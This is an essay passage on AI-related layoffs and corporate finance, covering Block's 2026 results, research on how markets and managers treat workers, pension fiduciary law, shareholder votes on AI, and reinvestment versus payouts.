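Whether Block made a loss or a profit in the next quarter depends on which measure investors use. Its *Form 8-K* (2026) reports an operating loss of $172 million for the first three months of the year, after $852 million in restructuring charges and provisions for legal costs. Adjusted operating income, which excludes those costs, was a record $728 million, compared with a forecast of $600 million. Block raised its forecasts for the year again.

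Block also reported that each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to its live software in mid-April as in January, and that changes caused fewer incidents. Better tools could explain this, but so could the departure of less productive engineers, which would raise the average even if those who stayed worked no faster. Dorsey conceded in the spring that the company had made mistakes in deciding whom it needed, although it had kept some spare staff as a precaution. Adams (2026) reports in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that by August he was recommending the approach to other businesses.

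Third-quarter results in November were better still. Adjusted operating income rose 92 per cent from a year earlier. Block's accounts suggest the rise had several causes, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes it almost entirely to Cash App's lending. The table below uses Block's own figures and the losses on loans and payments reported in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). The line for other costs is the remainder.

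| Third quarter, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 2,662 | 3,240 | +578 |
| Losses on loans and payments | 363 | 602 | +239 |
| Other adjusted costs | 1,819 | 1,715 | −104 |
| Adjusted operating income | 480 | 923 | +443 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from growth in gross profit, after subtracting the extra losses on loans, and the rest came from lower costs. Costs would presumably have been higher without the job cuts, which Block estimates save it $200 million to $225 million a quarter. On that estimate, the cuts account for about half of the improvement, assuming the company lost no sales by dismissing so many people.

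On 4 November Block's shares rose 15.3 per cent to $87.63, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.6 per cent, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026). If Block's shares normally move in line with the market, the abnormal return was nearly 14 per cent. The price was then about 61 per cent above its level just before the February announcement and about 27 per cent above the after-hours peak. Lending growth, rising markets and new products in the intervening eight months could also have raised the price, so the gain is even weaker evidence about the job cuts than the first night's jump was.

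Investors also overlooked some bad news. Moadel (2026) reports in *Block Surges 16% on Earnings Beat and Raised Outlook* that Block had agreed in principle to pay $764 million to settle federal charges under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering.

On the day the shares jumped, Block told more employees it was eliminating their roles. In February, Dorsey had argued for a single large cut, saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The new notice covered customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. It mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not name AI. Baller Alert says the number affected is unknown. Departing staff got three months of health cover, compared with six for those who left in February.

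### How markets usually react to job cuts

Investors may take an announcement of job cuts as a sign that costs will fall, but also that the company may expect to sell less. In *The Changing Relationship between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, Farber and Hallock (2009) examined more than 4,000 such announcements by large American companies between 1970 and 1999. In the early years, share prices tended to fall after an announcement. The reactions became less negative over time, though investors still did not reliably reward job cuts. The change was possibly because more companies were cutting jobs to become efficient and fewer because demand had dropped.

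Hallock had also studied pay in *Layoffs, Top Executive Pay, and Firm Performance* (1998). Chief executives whose companies had announced layoffs earned more and got bigger rises than other chief executives. The difference disappeared once he accounted for other features of the companies, such as size, because large companies both pay more and announce more layoffs. Cutting jobs may therefore not in itself raise a chief executive's pay.

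More recent evidence also suggests that investors question the reasons companies give for layoffs. Analysts at Goldman Sachs found that investors had stopped rewarding layoffs that companies presented as restructuring (Fortune, 2025). Companies that had recently announced layoffs had slower profit growth than others in their industries, and their debts and interest costs were growing faster. The analysts thought the most obvious explanation was that investors did not believe the companies' stated reasons. Block could show fast growth alongside its cuts, which made what it said about AI much easier to believe.

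CNBC followed 23 companies that had explicitly linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price, by about 25 per cent on average, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Nike had lost about 35 per cent, Salesforce about 32 per cent and Fiverr 54 per cent. Pluang's *Over half of S&P 500 firms saw stock drops after AI-related layoffs* (2026) adds that the experts CNBC consulted saw many of the layoffs as ordinary cost-cutting, without clear productivity gains.

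These figures do not support the idea that announcing AI layoffs reliably raises a share price, nor do they show that it lowers one. If each share were as likely to fall as to rise, at least 13 out of 23 would fall about a third of the time. The average fall of 25 per cent covers only the shares that fell, and if the other ten had gained 32.5 per cent on average, all 23 together would have broken even. The companies also made their announcements on different dates, so other events had longer to affect some prices than others. Investors may have sold shares in Salesforce and Fiverr, for instance, because they feared that AI would replace what those companies sell.

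A better test would be an event study that covers the first day or two after each announcement, subtracts the market's movement, and excludes companies that published results at the same time. It would still measure only what investors expected. The telephone company's chief executive can probably expect Option A to raise the share price only if investors believe the savings are real and the rest of the business is healthy.

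### Managers who studied business

Market pressure cannot easily explain why two managers with similar shareholders treat their staff differently. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) studied whether a manager's education makes a difference in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*. They followed companies in the United States and Denmark that switched from a chief executive without a business degree to one who had one, and compared them with companies that did not.

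| Within five years of the appointment | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | −6% | −3% |
| Labour's share of income | −5 percentage points | −3 percentage points |

Labour's share is the part of the value a company produces that goes to its employees. The falls are relative to the other companies, so employees' pay did not necessarily shrink. Sales, investment and employment grew no faster under the new managers.

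A struggling company might appoint a business graduate because it plans to hold wages down, and the study addresses this possibility in several ways. Wages at the two groups of companies had followed similar paths before the appointments. The results also held when the previous manager had retired or died, events that a company does not time to suit its wage policy. In Denmark, the study used role models' influence on what young people chose to study to separate the effect of a business education from the kind of person who seeks one.

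The most revealing test used sudden increases in foreign demand for a company's exports. Managers without business degrees shared the resulting profits with their employees, while managers with business degrees did not. The business graduates were no better at turning the extra demand into sales or profits. This is good evidence that beliefs and habits learned in education can affect how a company divides its income, even among companies in the same country and under the same company law.

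The study suggests that who runs a company can affect how it shares the gains from AI. Suppose the telephone company chooses Option B and earns an extra $5 million a year because its staff work faster with AI tools. One chief executive might put $1 million of that into higher pay, while another, with the same board and shareholders, might put none of it into pay. A company might also instruct its AI scheduling system to treat pay as a cost to minimise, or as something to raise when the business does well.

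The study does not show that business graduates would choose Option A more often. Employment did not grow more slowly under these managers, so the study is evidence about wages, not about replacing people. The appointments also came before today's AI, when companies could not so easily do without the employees whose pay they held down. Where AI makes that easier, the difference between the two groups of managers might grow, or it might vanish if competition forces every company to automate.

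### Concentrated shareholders

*Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor* (Falato, Kim and von Wachter, 2022) is about shareholders instead. Institutions such as asset managers and pension funds have come to own much more of the American stock market, often in large stakes. A fund with 5 per cent of a company has more reason to watch its managers, and more votes to threaten them with, than 5,000 people with a few shares each. The researchers used Census Bureau records of individual workplaces from 1982 to 2015 to see what happened after a company's shares became concentrated among such institutions.

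The study compared each workplace with itself before and after the change, accounting for trends in the same industry and area. It also compared companies where large institutional stakes had increased sharply with companies where they had not. Both methods showed that employment and wages fell relative to other workplaces. The effects were stronger where unions were weak or few other employers were nearby, and where the new owners were activists or long-term investors with large holdings.

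Because shareholders' returns rose but output per worker did not, the study concludes that shareholders mostly gained what employees had lost. It estimates that the growth of concentrated institutional ownership could explain about a quarter of the long decline in labour's share of American income. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because it extends results from particular companies to the whole economy, where a worker who loses one job may find another.

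An investor might also buy into a company because it expects managers to cut jobs soon. The comparisons with similar workplaces reduce this problem but do not remove it, because shareholders were not assigned to companies at random. The records also do not show whether a fund demanded job cuts or managers made them without being asked, to please the fund.

If the same pattern holds for AI, the telephone company is more likely to choose Option A after an activist buys a large stake than while thousands of small investors own it. The call-centre staff would be most at risk in a town with no union and no other large employer. But productivity did not rise when jobs were lost in the study, whereas AI may allow a company to produce more with fewer people. Owners could then profit without taking anything from the employees who remain, so they might dismiss some staff but leave the others' wages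 unchanged.

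## What asset managers owe the people whose money they invest

The institutions in Falato, Kim and von Wachter's study mostly invest other people's money, and the law restricts what they can do with it. In the United States, the people who run a company's pension plan owe its members a stricter duty than directors owe shareholders, and the business judgment rule does not protect them as it protects directors.

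### Only financial benefits count

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, governs most private-sector pension plans in America, including 401(k) plans, in which employees choose from a list of funds that their employer has approved. Under section 404, a plan's managers must act solely in the interest of its members, and only to provide benefits and pay reasonable expenses. They must also act with the care and skill of a prudent person who knows the business, and diversify the investments. These duties apply to voting shares as well as buying and selling them, because the right to vote comes with the shares, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on the Exercise of Shareholder Rights*.

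Courts do not count keeping a job as a benefit to a retirement plan's members, because of the US Supreme Court's decision in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014). Fifth Third, a bank, ran a retirement plan that held many of the bank's own shares, which lost about three-quarters of their value between 2007 and 2009. Employees sued the plan's managers for keeping the shares. The managers argued that judges should presume this was prudent, because Congress wanted employees to own part of their company. The Court unanimously rejected that presumption. A note by the law firm Alston & Bird (2014) quotes the passage that limits "benefits" to financial ones such as retirement income and excludes anything else employees might gain from owning their employer's stock.

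Suppose a call-centre worker's 401(k) plan holds shares in the telephone company that employs them. The plan's managers cannot vote against Option A, which would replace most support staff with AI, just to save the worker's job. They could vote against it only if they thought it would hurt the plan's investments.

Most American states apply a similar rule to private trusts. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, judges assess each investment as part of the whole portfolio, so a trustee is not liable for the collapse of one stock if owning it made sense within that portfolio. The trustee must still invest solely in the interest of the beneficiaries.

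The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers asset managers more generally and gives clients more choice. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the Act makes investment advisers fiduciaries. In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained that an adviser must serve the client's best interest in light of the client's own objectives. A church can tell its asset manager to avoid gambling companies. It could also tell the manager to avoid companies that replace staff with AI, and the manager would have to comply. An ERISA plan could give that instruction only for financial reasons.

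An index fund holds every company in a list such as the S&P 500. Its manager has promised to match the index, so it cannot sell the telephone company's shares even if it dislikes Option A. The manager can influence the company only by voting and talking to the board.

### The miners' pension fund

A dispute over coal showed British trustees what their duty excludes. In the early 1980s, the mineworkers' pension scheme had about £3 billion and ten trustees, five from the National Coal Board and five from the miners' union. The union's trustees, led by its president, Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped adding to its overseas investments, sold its existing ones when the time was right, and kept out of energy businesses that competed with coal. They believed these restrictions would help the industry that employed the members.

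In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), the judge, Robert Megarry, ruled against them. He held that trustees must put their own politics aside, and that where a trust exists to provide money, the beneficiaries' best interests are normally their best financial interests. Many of the scheme's members were retired miners or widows who no longer depended on the coal industry for work, and any help the scheme's investments gave to coal was too remote to count as a benefit to them. Megarry allowed for rare exceptions, such as a trust whose beneficiaries all strongly disapprove of alcohol and would rather have less money than profit from it.

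He also discussed an American case, *Withers v. Teachers' Retirement System* (1978). In 1975 New York's teachers' pension fund agreed to buy bonds from the city, which was close to bankruptcy. A federal judge upheld the decision because much of the fund's income came from the city, and noted that the trustees had not been trying to save teachers' jobs. By the same reasoning, trustees of the telephone company's own pension scheme could object to an AI project because it might bankrupt the company, which pays into the scheme, but not because it would put the scheme's members out of work.

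In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, proposed two conditions for pension trustees to act on non-financial concerns. Trustees should have good reason to think that members share the concern, and the decision should not risk significant financial harm to the scheme. A scheme could therefore avoid a company that uses AI for mass surveillance if its members objected and the portfolio would do about as well without that company. Trustees would struggle to show that members agreed on a controversial matter such as automation.

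Charities have more freedom than pension funds because they invest to support a charitable purpose rather than to pay pensions. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two environmental charities wanted to exclude investments that did not fit the Paris climate agreement, which might have ruled out more than half of listed companies. The High Court allowed this, ruling that trustees can weigh an investment's conflict with their charity's purposes against the likely financial loss from excluding it, provided they do so carefully. A charity that helps unemployed people could presumably use the same argument to avoid investing in companies that automate aggressively.

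### Return for the risk taken

Pension managers talk about risk-adjusted return because a high return may just be the reward for a dangerous bet. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − return on safe cash) / volatility

Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, or roughly how far they stray from their average in a typical year. Suppose every share has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 30%, while safe cash pays 3%. Suppose also that any two shares have a correlation of 0.3, so they tend to rise and fall together, but only loosely. An equal mix of *n* shares then has a volatility of

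30% × √(1/n + 0.3 × (1 − 1/n))

| Number of companies | Expected return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 30.0% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 8% | 18.2% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 8% | 16.6% | 0.30 |
| No limit | 8% | 16.4% | 0.30 |

Spreading the money over a hundred companies nearly doubles the ratio without lowering the expected return, which is why the law generally requires diversification. Adding more companies after that hardly helps, because the remaining risk is systematic risk, which companies share, such as the risk of a recession or a financial crisis.

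The telephone company matters to such a portfolio only through its small effect on the total. The nurse whose savings are in the fund also has a salary, pays rent and uses roads and hospitals, and none of these appear in the ratio. If the fund owns shares in a landlord that uses AI to raise rents, the nurse's pension may gain a little while the nurse pays more rent, but the fund's manager has to consider only the pension gain.

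### One automation project, three totals

Suppose a company automates a large part of its work and gains 100 in profit. Other listed companies lose 60, because customers have less to spend and some of those companies' staff lose time dealing with the new system. Workers lose 80 in wages, after counting what they earn in new jobs.

| | The company's directors | A diversified fund | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
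| The company's profit | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Other listed companies' profits | not counted | −60 | −60 |
| Workers' wages | not counted | not counted | −80 |
| Total | +100 | +40 | −40 |

The fund here owns the same fraction of every listed company, so it gains whenever the market as a whole gains. Under Laster's ruling in *McRitchie*, directors do not have to consider the project from the fund's side, but a fund that did so would sometimes reach a different conclusion from theirs. If the loss to other companies were 120 instead of 60, the directors would still want to go ahead, but the fund would be better off if they stopped.

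The correction has a limit, though. With the other figures unchanged, society loses if the project costs other companies more than 20, but the fund loses only if that cost exceeds 100. If the cost is between 20 and 100, a perfectly informed fund manager who cared only about the portfolio would support a project that made people poorer overall.

Even when the workers are also savers in the fund, their pensions return very little of the wages they lose. Suppose the figures are in millions of pounds, the listed companies are worth £2.5 trillion in total, and 4,000 workers share the wage loss equally. A worker with £50,000 in the fund gains 80p as an investor, which the pension manager has to count, and loses £20,000 in wages.

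### Investors who look after the whole market

James Hawley and Andrew Williams argued in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000) that large pension funds had become "universal owners", with a stake in so much of the economy that they would pay for many of the harms their companies caused. They thought these funds should care about things that affect every business, such as education, and should discourage companies from profiting at the expense of the rest of the portfolio.

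*Systematic Stewardship* (2022), by the law professor Jeffrey Gordon, gave this idea a firmer basis in finance. An index fund has already diversified away the risks of individual companies, so trying to improve one company at a time does little for its investors. They still face systematic risk. In the table of Sharpe ratios, lowering the shared volatility from 16.4% to 15% would raise the ratio from 0.30 to 0.33, which further diversification could not do. Gordon wanted asset managers to use their votes to reduce climate risk, threats to the financial system and threats to social stability. He presented this as a way to earn better risk-adjusted returns, so it fits the ordinary duty to savers.

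AI could affect a portfolio through social stability. If several companies dismissed large numbers of people at once and this caused a slump or a political crisis, the whole portfolio would suffer. To prevent that, a fund manager could press companies to retrain staff or to automate more slowly. But the 80 in lost wages would still count only through its effect on share prices, so the calculation would leave out workers who quietly took worse jobs.

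Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whose objection about competition Laster used against McRitchie, examined the practical problems in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (2023). A fund manager can easily support a policy that helps every company, but it is much harder to support one that makes one company poorer for the sake of the others, because that company's directors have a duty to its own shareholders. The manager's clients may disagree as well. A large firm runs some funds that own the whole market and others that own only telephone companies, and it owes a duty to the investors in each. If it persuaded the telephone company to give up 100 so that others could avoid losing 120, the investors in the telephone fund could reasonably ask whether it was acting in their interest.

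Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst doubt that index fund managers would try very hard in any case. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), they pointed out that managers pay the whole cost of supervising companies and keep only a tiny part of the benefit. In the version of the example where other companies lose £120 million, the market as a whole loses £20 million. A manager that holds 5% of every company for its clients would save them £1 million by stopping the project. If it charged a yearly fee of 0.05% of assets, its own income would rise by £500 a year. At the time, BlackRock, the largest asset manager, had about 45 people working on stewardship for more than 11,000 companies.

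Managers also have a reason to stay on good terms with corporate executives, since companies choose who runs their employees' pension plans. Gordon's approach is less affected by the cost problem than Bebchuk and Hirst's examples suggest, because a manager can apply one voting policy on, say, AI safety reporting to thousands of companies. The approach would do little about a single decision like Option A, because somebody would have to study the company and estimate what its plans would cost everybody else.

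### *Spence v. American Airlines*

Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued American Airlines in 2023 over its employee retirement plan. BlackRock managed more than $10 billion of the plan's money, and Spence complained that BlackRock was using the employees' shares to pursue environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. The dispute was about how BlackRock voted and what it said to companies. Much of it concerned a 2021 vote at the oil company Exxon, where BlackRock had supported board candidates nominated by an activist fund. The funds BlackRock managed for the plan were not themselves ESG funds, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Practical Takeaways from Spence v. American Airlines, Inc. for ERISA Plan Fiduciaries* (2025).

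Judge Reed O'Connor heard the case without a jury and gave a split decision in January 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, 2025). He found that the airline had been prudent. It had supervised its managers at least as thoroughly as other employers did, and BlackRock charged low fees and earned returns at least comparable with the alternatives. Nobody could name another plan that had dropped BlackRock over the Exxon vote. O'Connor plainly disliked this result and accused the industry's leaders of setting a standard that protected themselves.

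The duty of loyalty depends on motive, so American could not defend itself by showing that everybody else behaved the same way. BlackRock owned 5% of American's shares and had financed about $400 million of its debt. The employee who supervised the plan's investment managers day to day also handled the airline's own dealings with BlackRock, and had mentioned the debt, the shareholding and the $10 billion together in an email. American also had its own climate goals. O'Connor concluded that the airline had let these corporate interests influence how it ran the plan and had failed to question how BlackRock used the votes.

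The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2025) followed in September. Spence got no damages because he had not proved that the plan lost money. Instead, O'Connor ordered American to:

- stop any voting or other shareholder activity for the plan that pursued non-financial ends and was not in the members' exclusive financial interest;
- appoint two independent members to the committee that runs the plan, for five years;
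- certify to members every year that the plan's managers invest only for "provable financial performance" and vote only to maximise long-term returns;
- publish its own and its managers' memberships of climate and diversity groups;
- keep staff who deal with a large shareholder or lender on the airline's behalf away from the plan, if that firm also manages the plan's money.

In February 2026 O'Connor refused to reconsider but accepted American's proposals for complying and gave it 150 days to do so. The airline can collect the certificates from its managers and have an outside consultant review them (Martin, Amert and colleagues, *Spence v. American Airlines*, 2026). O'Connor also awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million, which may encourage others to bring similar cases even if they cannot prove a loss.

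The ruling is strongest on the conflict of interest and weaker on ESG. O'Connor wrote that the evidence showed ESG investing was not in a plan's best financial interests, then found eight months later that nobody had shown a loss. In Bloomberg Law's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits*, a former Labor Department lawyer called the order "unusually prescriptive" and attributed it partly to the judge's hostility to ESG. Because the ruling comes from a trial court, other judges do not have to follow it.

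If they did, economy-wide stewardship would be at risk. A manager who voted against Option A to protect the rest of the portfolio would have a financial motive, as loyalty requires. But the saving would be losses avoided at hundreds of other companies, and it is hard to see how anyone could certify that as "provable financial performance".

### The Labor Department's rule

The US Department of Labor writes the detailed rules under ERISA, and they have changed with each president. In November 2020 the first Trump administration told plan managers to consider only financial factors. Two years later the Biden administration issued a new rule that let managers consider the economic effects of climate change and other ESG matters. Congress voted to cancel that rule in 2023, but Biden vetoed the resolution.

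On 23 November 2026 the department proposed to change the rule again. According to Almazora (2026), in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, the proposal would remove two provisions of the 2022 rule. One lets a plan's managers choose between two financially indistinguishable funds based on another benefit, such as one fund's preference for companies that retrain their workers. The other lets an employer consider what employees want when choosing which funds to offer, as long as the funds meet financial criteria. The proposal would also remove the explicit mention of ESG and apply the same standard of loyalty to voting. The public has 60 days to comment, so the 2022 rule is still in force.

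The Labor Department accepts that its proposal is not a categorical ban on considering ESG factors, according to As You Sow's *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026), a statement by a campaign group that opposes the proposal. Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, goes too far in calling it a prohibition. A manager who thinks a company's careless use of AI will lead to expensive lawsuits could still avoid the shares for that reason. But a department official told reporters that ESG funds would "very rarely" be appropriate, and As You Sow cites the department's estimate that more than $15 billion would leave ESG-related investments, about half of what ERISA plans hold in them.

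For most savers, the list of funds would hardly change. Almazora reports that only about 5% of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025, and that these funds held less than 1% of plan assets on average. The rule on voting could matter more because it applies to the ordinary index funds that hold most of the money. In April 2026 the department had already issued guidance telling plan managers to vote for the "exclusive purpose of maximizing risk-adjusted return on investment" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). Its enforcement staff now have instructions to look for disloyalty, including the pursuit of ESG goals, and otherwise not to second-guess managers who followed a careful process. A bill passed by the US House of Representatives would write limits on voting into ERISA itself, so a later administration could not remove them on its own.

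A duty to consider only savers' financial interests can also restrain politicians who dislike ESG. An Oklahoma law required state bodies to withdraw money from financial firms that the state accused of boycotting oil and gas companies. Firms on the state's list managed more than 60% of its public employees' pension fund. In April 2026 the state's Supreme Court held that the law could not apply to the fund, because the constitution requires the fund to act solely in its members' interest. Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026) describes that ruling and a March lawsuit in which a 401(k) member accuses the plan's managers of ignoring the financial risks of climate change. Someone could bring a similar claim about AI, for instance against a plan that stayed heavily invested in businesses that AI was obviously about to replace.

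### British pension reform

British ministers have been more interested in directing pension money towards national goals than in keeping politics out of it. In May 2025, seventeen large pension providers promised to put 10% of their main workplace funds into private markets, such as infrastructure and unlisted companies, by 2030, with half of that in Britain. The Pension Schemes Bill, introduced by the government the following month, included a reserve power to make such investments compulsory. A scheme could ask for an exemption by showing that complying would cause its savers material financial harm.

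In late 2025 the government also promised to prepare guidance on trustees' investment duties, after complaints that fear of breaching them made trustees too cautious about considering risks such as climate change. ShareAction, a campaign group, has long wanted the law to let trustees consider how their investments affect members' standard of living. Such a law would come closer than anything in Gordon's proposal to counting the nurse's rent or the call-centre worker's wages. Guidance could make trustees more confident about treating mass unemployment as a risk to the portfolio. But unless the duty itself changes, *Cowan v Scargill* would still count against trustees who accepted a lower pension to protect members' jobs.

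### Votes on AI

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, and since 2023 some of these have been about AI. The votes are nearly always advisory, so the board can ignore a proposal even if a majority supports it. The best-known proposal came from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, which asked Apple to report on how it uses AI and what ethical guidelines it follows. The federation mentioned discrimination in hiring and possible mass layoffs from automation. Apple replied that such a report could reveal its plans to competitors. It had tried to leave the proposal off the ballot, arguing that it dealt with ordinary business, but the SEC's staff rejected that argument.

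| Company | Date of vote | What the proposal requested | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 38% |
| Meta | May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% |
| Netflix | June 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% |
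| Microsoft | December 2024 | Report on where it gets data to train AI | 36% |

All of these proposals failed, but support was high for a new subject. The low figures at Meta and Alphabet understate support among other shareholders, because the founders control more than half the votes. More than a third of the other shareholders' votes were probably in favour.

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and Legal & General, a large British asset manager, backed the proposal at Apple. Norges had published its expectations on AI the year before. It wanted boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI, and it wanted companies to be open about their systems and manage the risks properly. Norges owns a small part of almost every large listed company in the world, so it is about as close to a universal owner as any investor gets.

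The largest American managers were much less willing to support shareholder proposals. In the year to June 2024, Vanguard supported none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies, and BlackRock supported 20 of 493 worldwide, or 4%. Both said that many proposals were too prescriptive, dealt with matters that companies had already addressed, or had little to do with long-term returns. The following year, BlackRock's support fell below 2%, and Vanguard again supported none in the United States. The managers' stated reasons fit their duty to savers, but they also fit Bebchuk and Hirst's prediction that index fund managers will avoid trouble with executives. Voting records alone are not enough to tell which motive explains the votes.

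Some asset managers have started to let clients choose how the manager votes their shares. BlackRock and Vanguard offer many of their investors a menu of voting policies, from following the board's advice to giving more weight to social issues. This is the closest managers come to asking savers what they want, but savers can only choose among a few general policies, and a pension scheme may choose for them.

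Even if a proposal like the one at Apple had passed, the company would only have had to decide whether to write a report. No shareholder in these votes asked a board to choose something like Option B, which keeps the support staff and gives them AI tools. Companies could easily exclude such a request from the ballot, because they can leave out proposals about ordinary business, and staffing is a standard example.

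Since then it has become harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. In February 2025 the SEC's staff withdrew guidance that had favoured proposals on broad social issues, and went back to asking whether an issue matters to the particular company. The same month, the SEC warned that investors with more than 5% of a company could lose the right to use a simpler disclosure form if they pressed its managers too hard. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what this meant. In November 2025 the SEC's staff said they would stop reviewing most requests to exclude proposals for the coming season, which left companies to decide what to exclude and shareholders to sue if they disagreed. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies in the state accept proposals only from shareholders who own $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares.

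Politicians have also targeted proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to discourage the largest of them from promoting ESG. In its April guidance, the Labor Department warned that these firms may owe ERISA duties when they advise pension plans. Indiana, Kansas and Oklahoma passed laws that require advisers to make special disclosures when they recommend voting against a company's management. Judges have temporarily blocked the Indiana and Kansas laws, but only for the firms that challenged them.

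In principle, someone who votes a pension plan's shares needs a financial reason for voting either way. A manager should be ready to explain how supporting or opposing a report on AI at the telephone company would help savers. But the three states' laws apply only to advice against management, and the Labor Department's enforcement staff are looking for ESG goals, so voting with the board is much safer.

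## Whether profits are reinvested or paid out

A pension manager who votes only for financial return has no reason to prefer a bigger company to a smaller one. Under shareholder primacy, directors should reinvest profit only in projects that earn more than shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk, and pay out the rest. How much capital companies accumulate therefore depends on how many such projects they have and whether managers follow this rule.

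### The arithmetic of retained profit

If a company raises no outside money, its capital grows each year by

growth = share of profit retained × return on capital

Suppose a company has $100 million of capital and always earns 15% on it.

| | Retains 20% of profit | Retains 80% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth a year | 3% | 12% |
| Dividend in the first year | $12m | $3m |
| Capital after 20 years | $181m | $965m |
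| Dividend in year 21 | $21.7m | $28.9m |

Retaining 80% of profits lowers dividends for the first 17 years and raises them after that. If shareholders could earn 8% elsewhere, the wait is worthwhile, because a dollar reinvested at 15% brings in 15 cents a year, and 15 cents a year forever is worth 0.15/0.08, or about $1.88. A dollar reinvested at 5% is worth only about 63 cents, so shareholders would rather be paid the dollar.

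The board should judge the next project by its own return, which can be much lower than the company's average. The telephone company might earn 15% on masts it built years ago and 5% on another mast in a town that already has a good signal. Options A and B both return more than 8% in the finance department's five-year figures, so a board loyal to shareholders should fund whichever it prefers before it pays a dividend. It should not build the extra mast just because it has money left.

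### Too much investment or too little

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers dislike paying out free cash flow, which he defined as the cash a company has left after funding every project that earns at least the cost of capital. They would rather use it to expand the company, he argued, because growth brings them power and higher pay, and creates senior jobs into which they can promote people. If they pay the cash out, they may also have to ask investors for money later, and investors will look at their plans.

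Jensen's main example was oil. The price of crude rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. Demand had fallen and the industry had too much capacity, so it needed to shrink. But its managers kept exploring, and bought retailers, mines and an office equipment maker. By estimates Jensen cited, what the companies found was worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for every dollar they spent. When an oil company announced more exploration, its share price tended to fall, whereas investors usually welcomed higher investment by industrial companies.

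Jensen recommended debt as a restraint because lenders can take a company to bankruptcy court if it stops paying them, while shareholders cannot do so over a missed dividend. He predicted that share prices would rise when companies unexpectedly paid out more and fall when they asked investors for new money. He made an exception for companies that had profitable projects but could not yet fund them, and the companies building AI say they are in that position.

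The economist William Lazonick worries that companies keep too little of their profits. In *Stock buybacks*, he describes a change from "retain-and-reinvest", in which companies reinvest their earnings in workers' skills, to "downsize-and-distribute", in which they dismiss experienced staff and give the cash to shareholders. In *Innovative Enterprise and Sustainable Prosperity* (2017), he dates the change to the late 1970s and blames executives' share-based pay. He particularly criticises buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares. Sellers get the cash, and the remaining shareholders each own a larger part of the company.

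Between 2003 and 2012, 449 large American companies spent 54 per cent of their earnings on buybacks and another 37 per cent on dividends, according to figures from Lazonick quoted in *Profits Without Prosperity*, a newsletter article named after his 2014 essay. Companies deduct wages and most research costs before they calculate their earnings, so the article is wrong to say that this left 9 per cent for everything else, including research, training and pay rises. The figures do show that these companies used little of their profit to expand. But shareholders who receive cash from one company can invest it in another, and Jensen would have welcomed such payouts from the oil companies.

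The evidence on total investment gives Lazonick some support. In *Investmentless Growth*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2018) compared thirty years of private investment in the United States with profits and with Tobin's Q, the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their assets. When Q is high, investors value a new factory at more than it costs to build, so companies should be building. From the early 2000s, companies invested less than their profits and Q implied.

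About a third of the decline in measured investment came from a shift towards intangible assets such as software, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* summary of the paper. Gutiérrez and Philippon found most support for two explanations of the rest: weaker competition and pressure from shareholders. Industries with fewer competitors, or whose companies had the same large shareholders, invested less. Within an industry, the shortfall came from companies owned by investors who hold broad portfolios and rarely trade, and these companies spent an unusually large share of their free cash on buybacks. Index investors may partly have ended up owning companies that had less to invest in, so the study is better evidence of the correlation than of its cause.

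If Jensen is right, managers with plenty of cash will build too many AI data centres. Lazonick's theory implies that they will cut jobs and buy back shares instead. Gutiérrez and Philippon's results suggest that the largest cloud companies, which have few competitors and many index investors, will invest too little until someone threatens their business.

### The AI build-out

Until recently these companies both reinvested their profits and paid them out. In 2024 Alphabet spent about $52 billion on buildings and equipment and $62 billion on buying back its shares. Meta spent about $39 billion on buildings and equipment and $30 billion on buybacks. Both also paid dividends, which were much smaller than their buybacks. Microsoft paid about $24 billion in dividends in its 2025 financial year and spent $18 billion on buybacks. Amazon has never paid a dividend.

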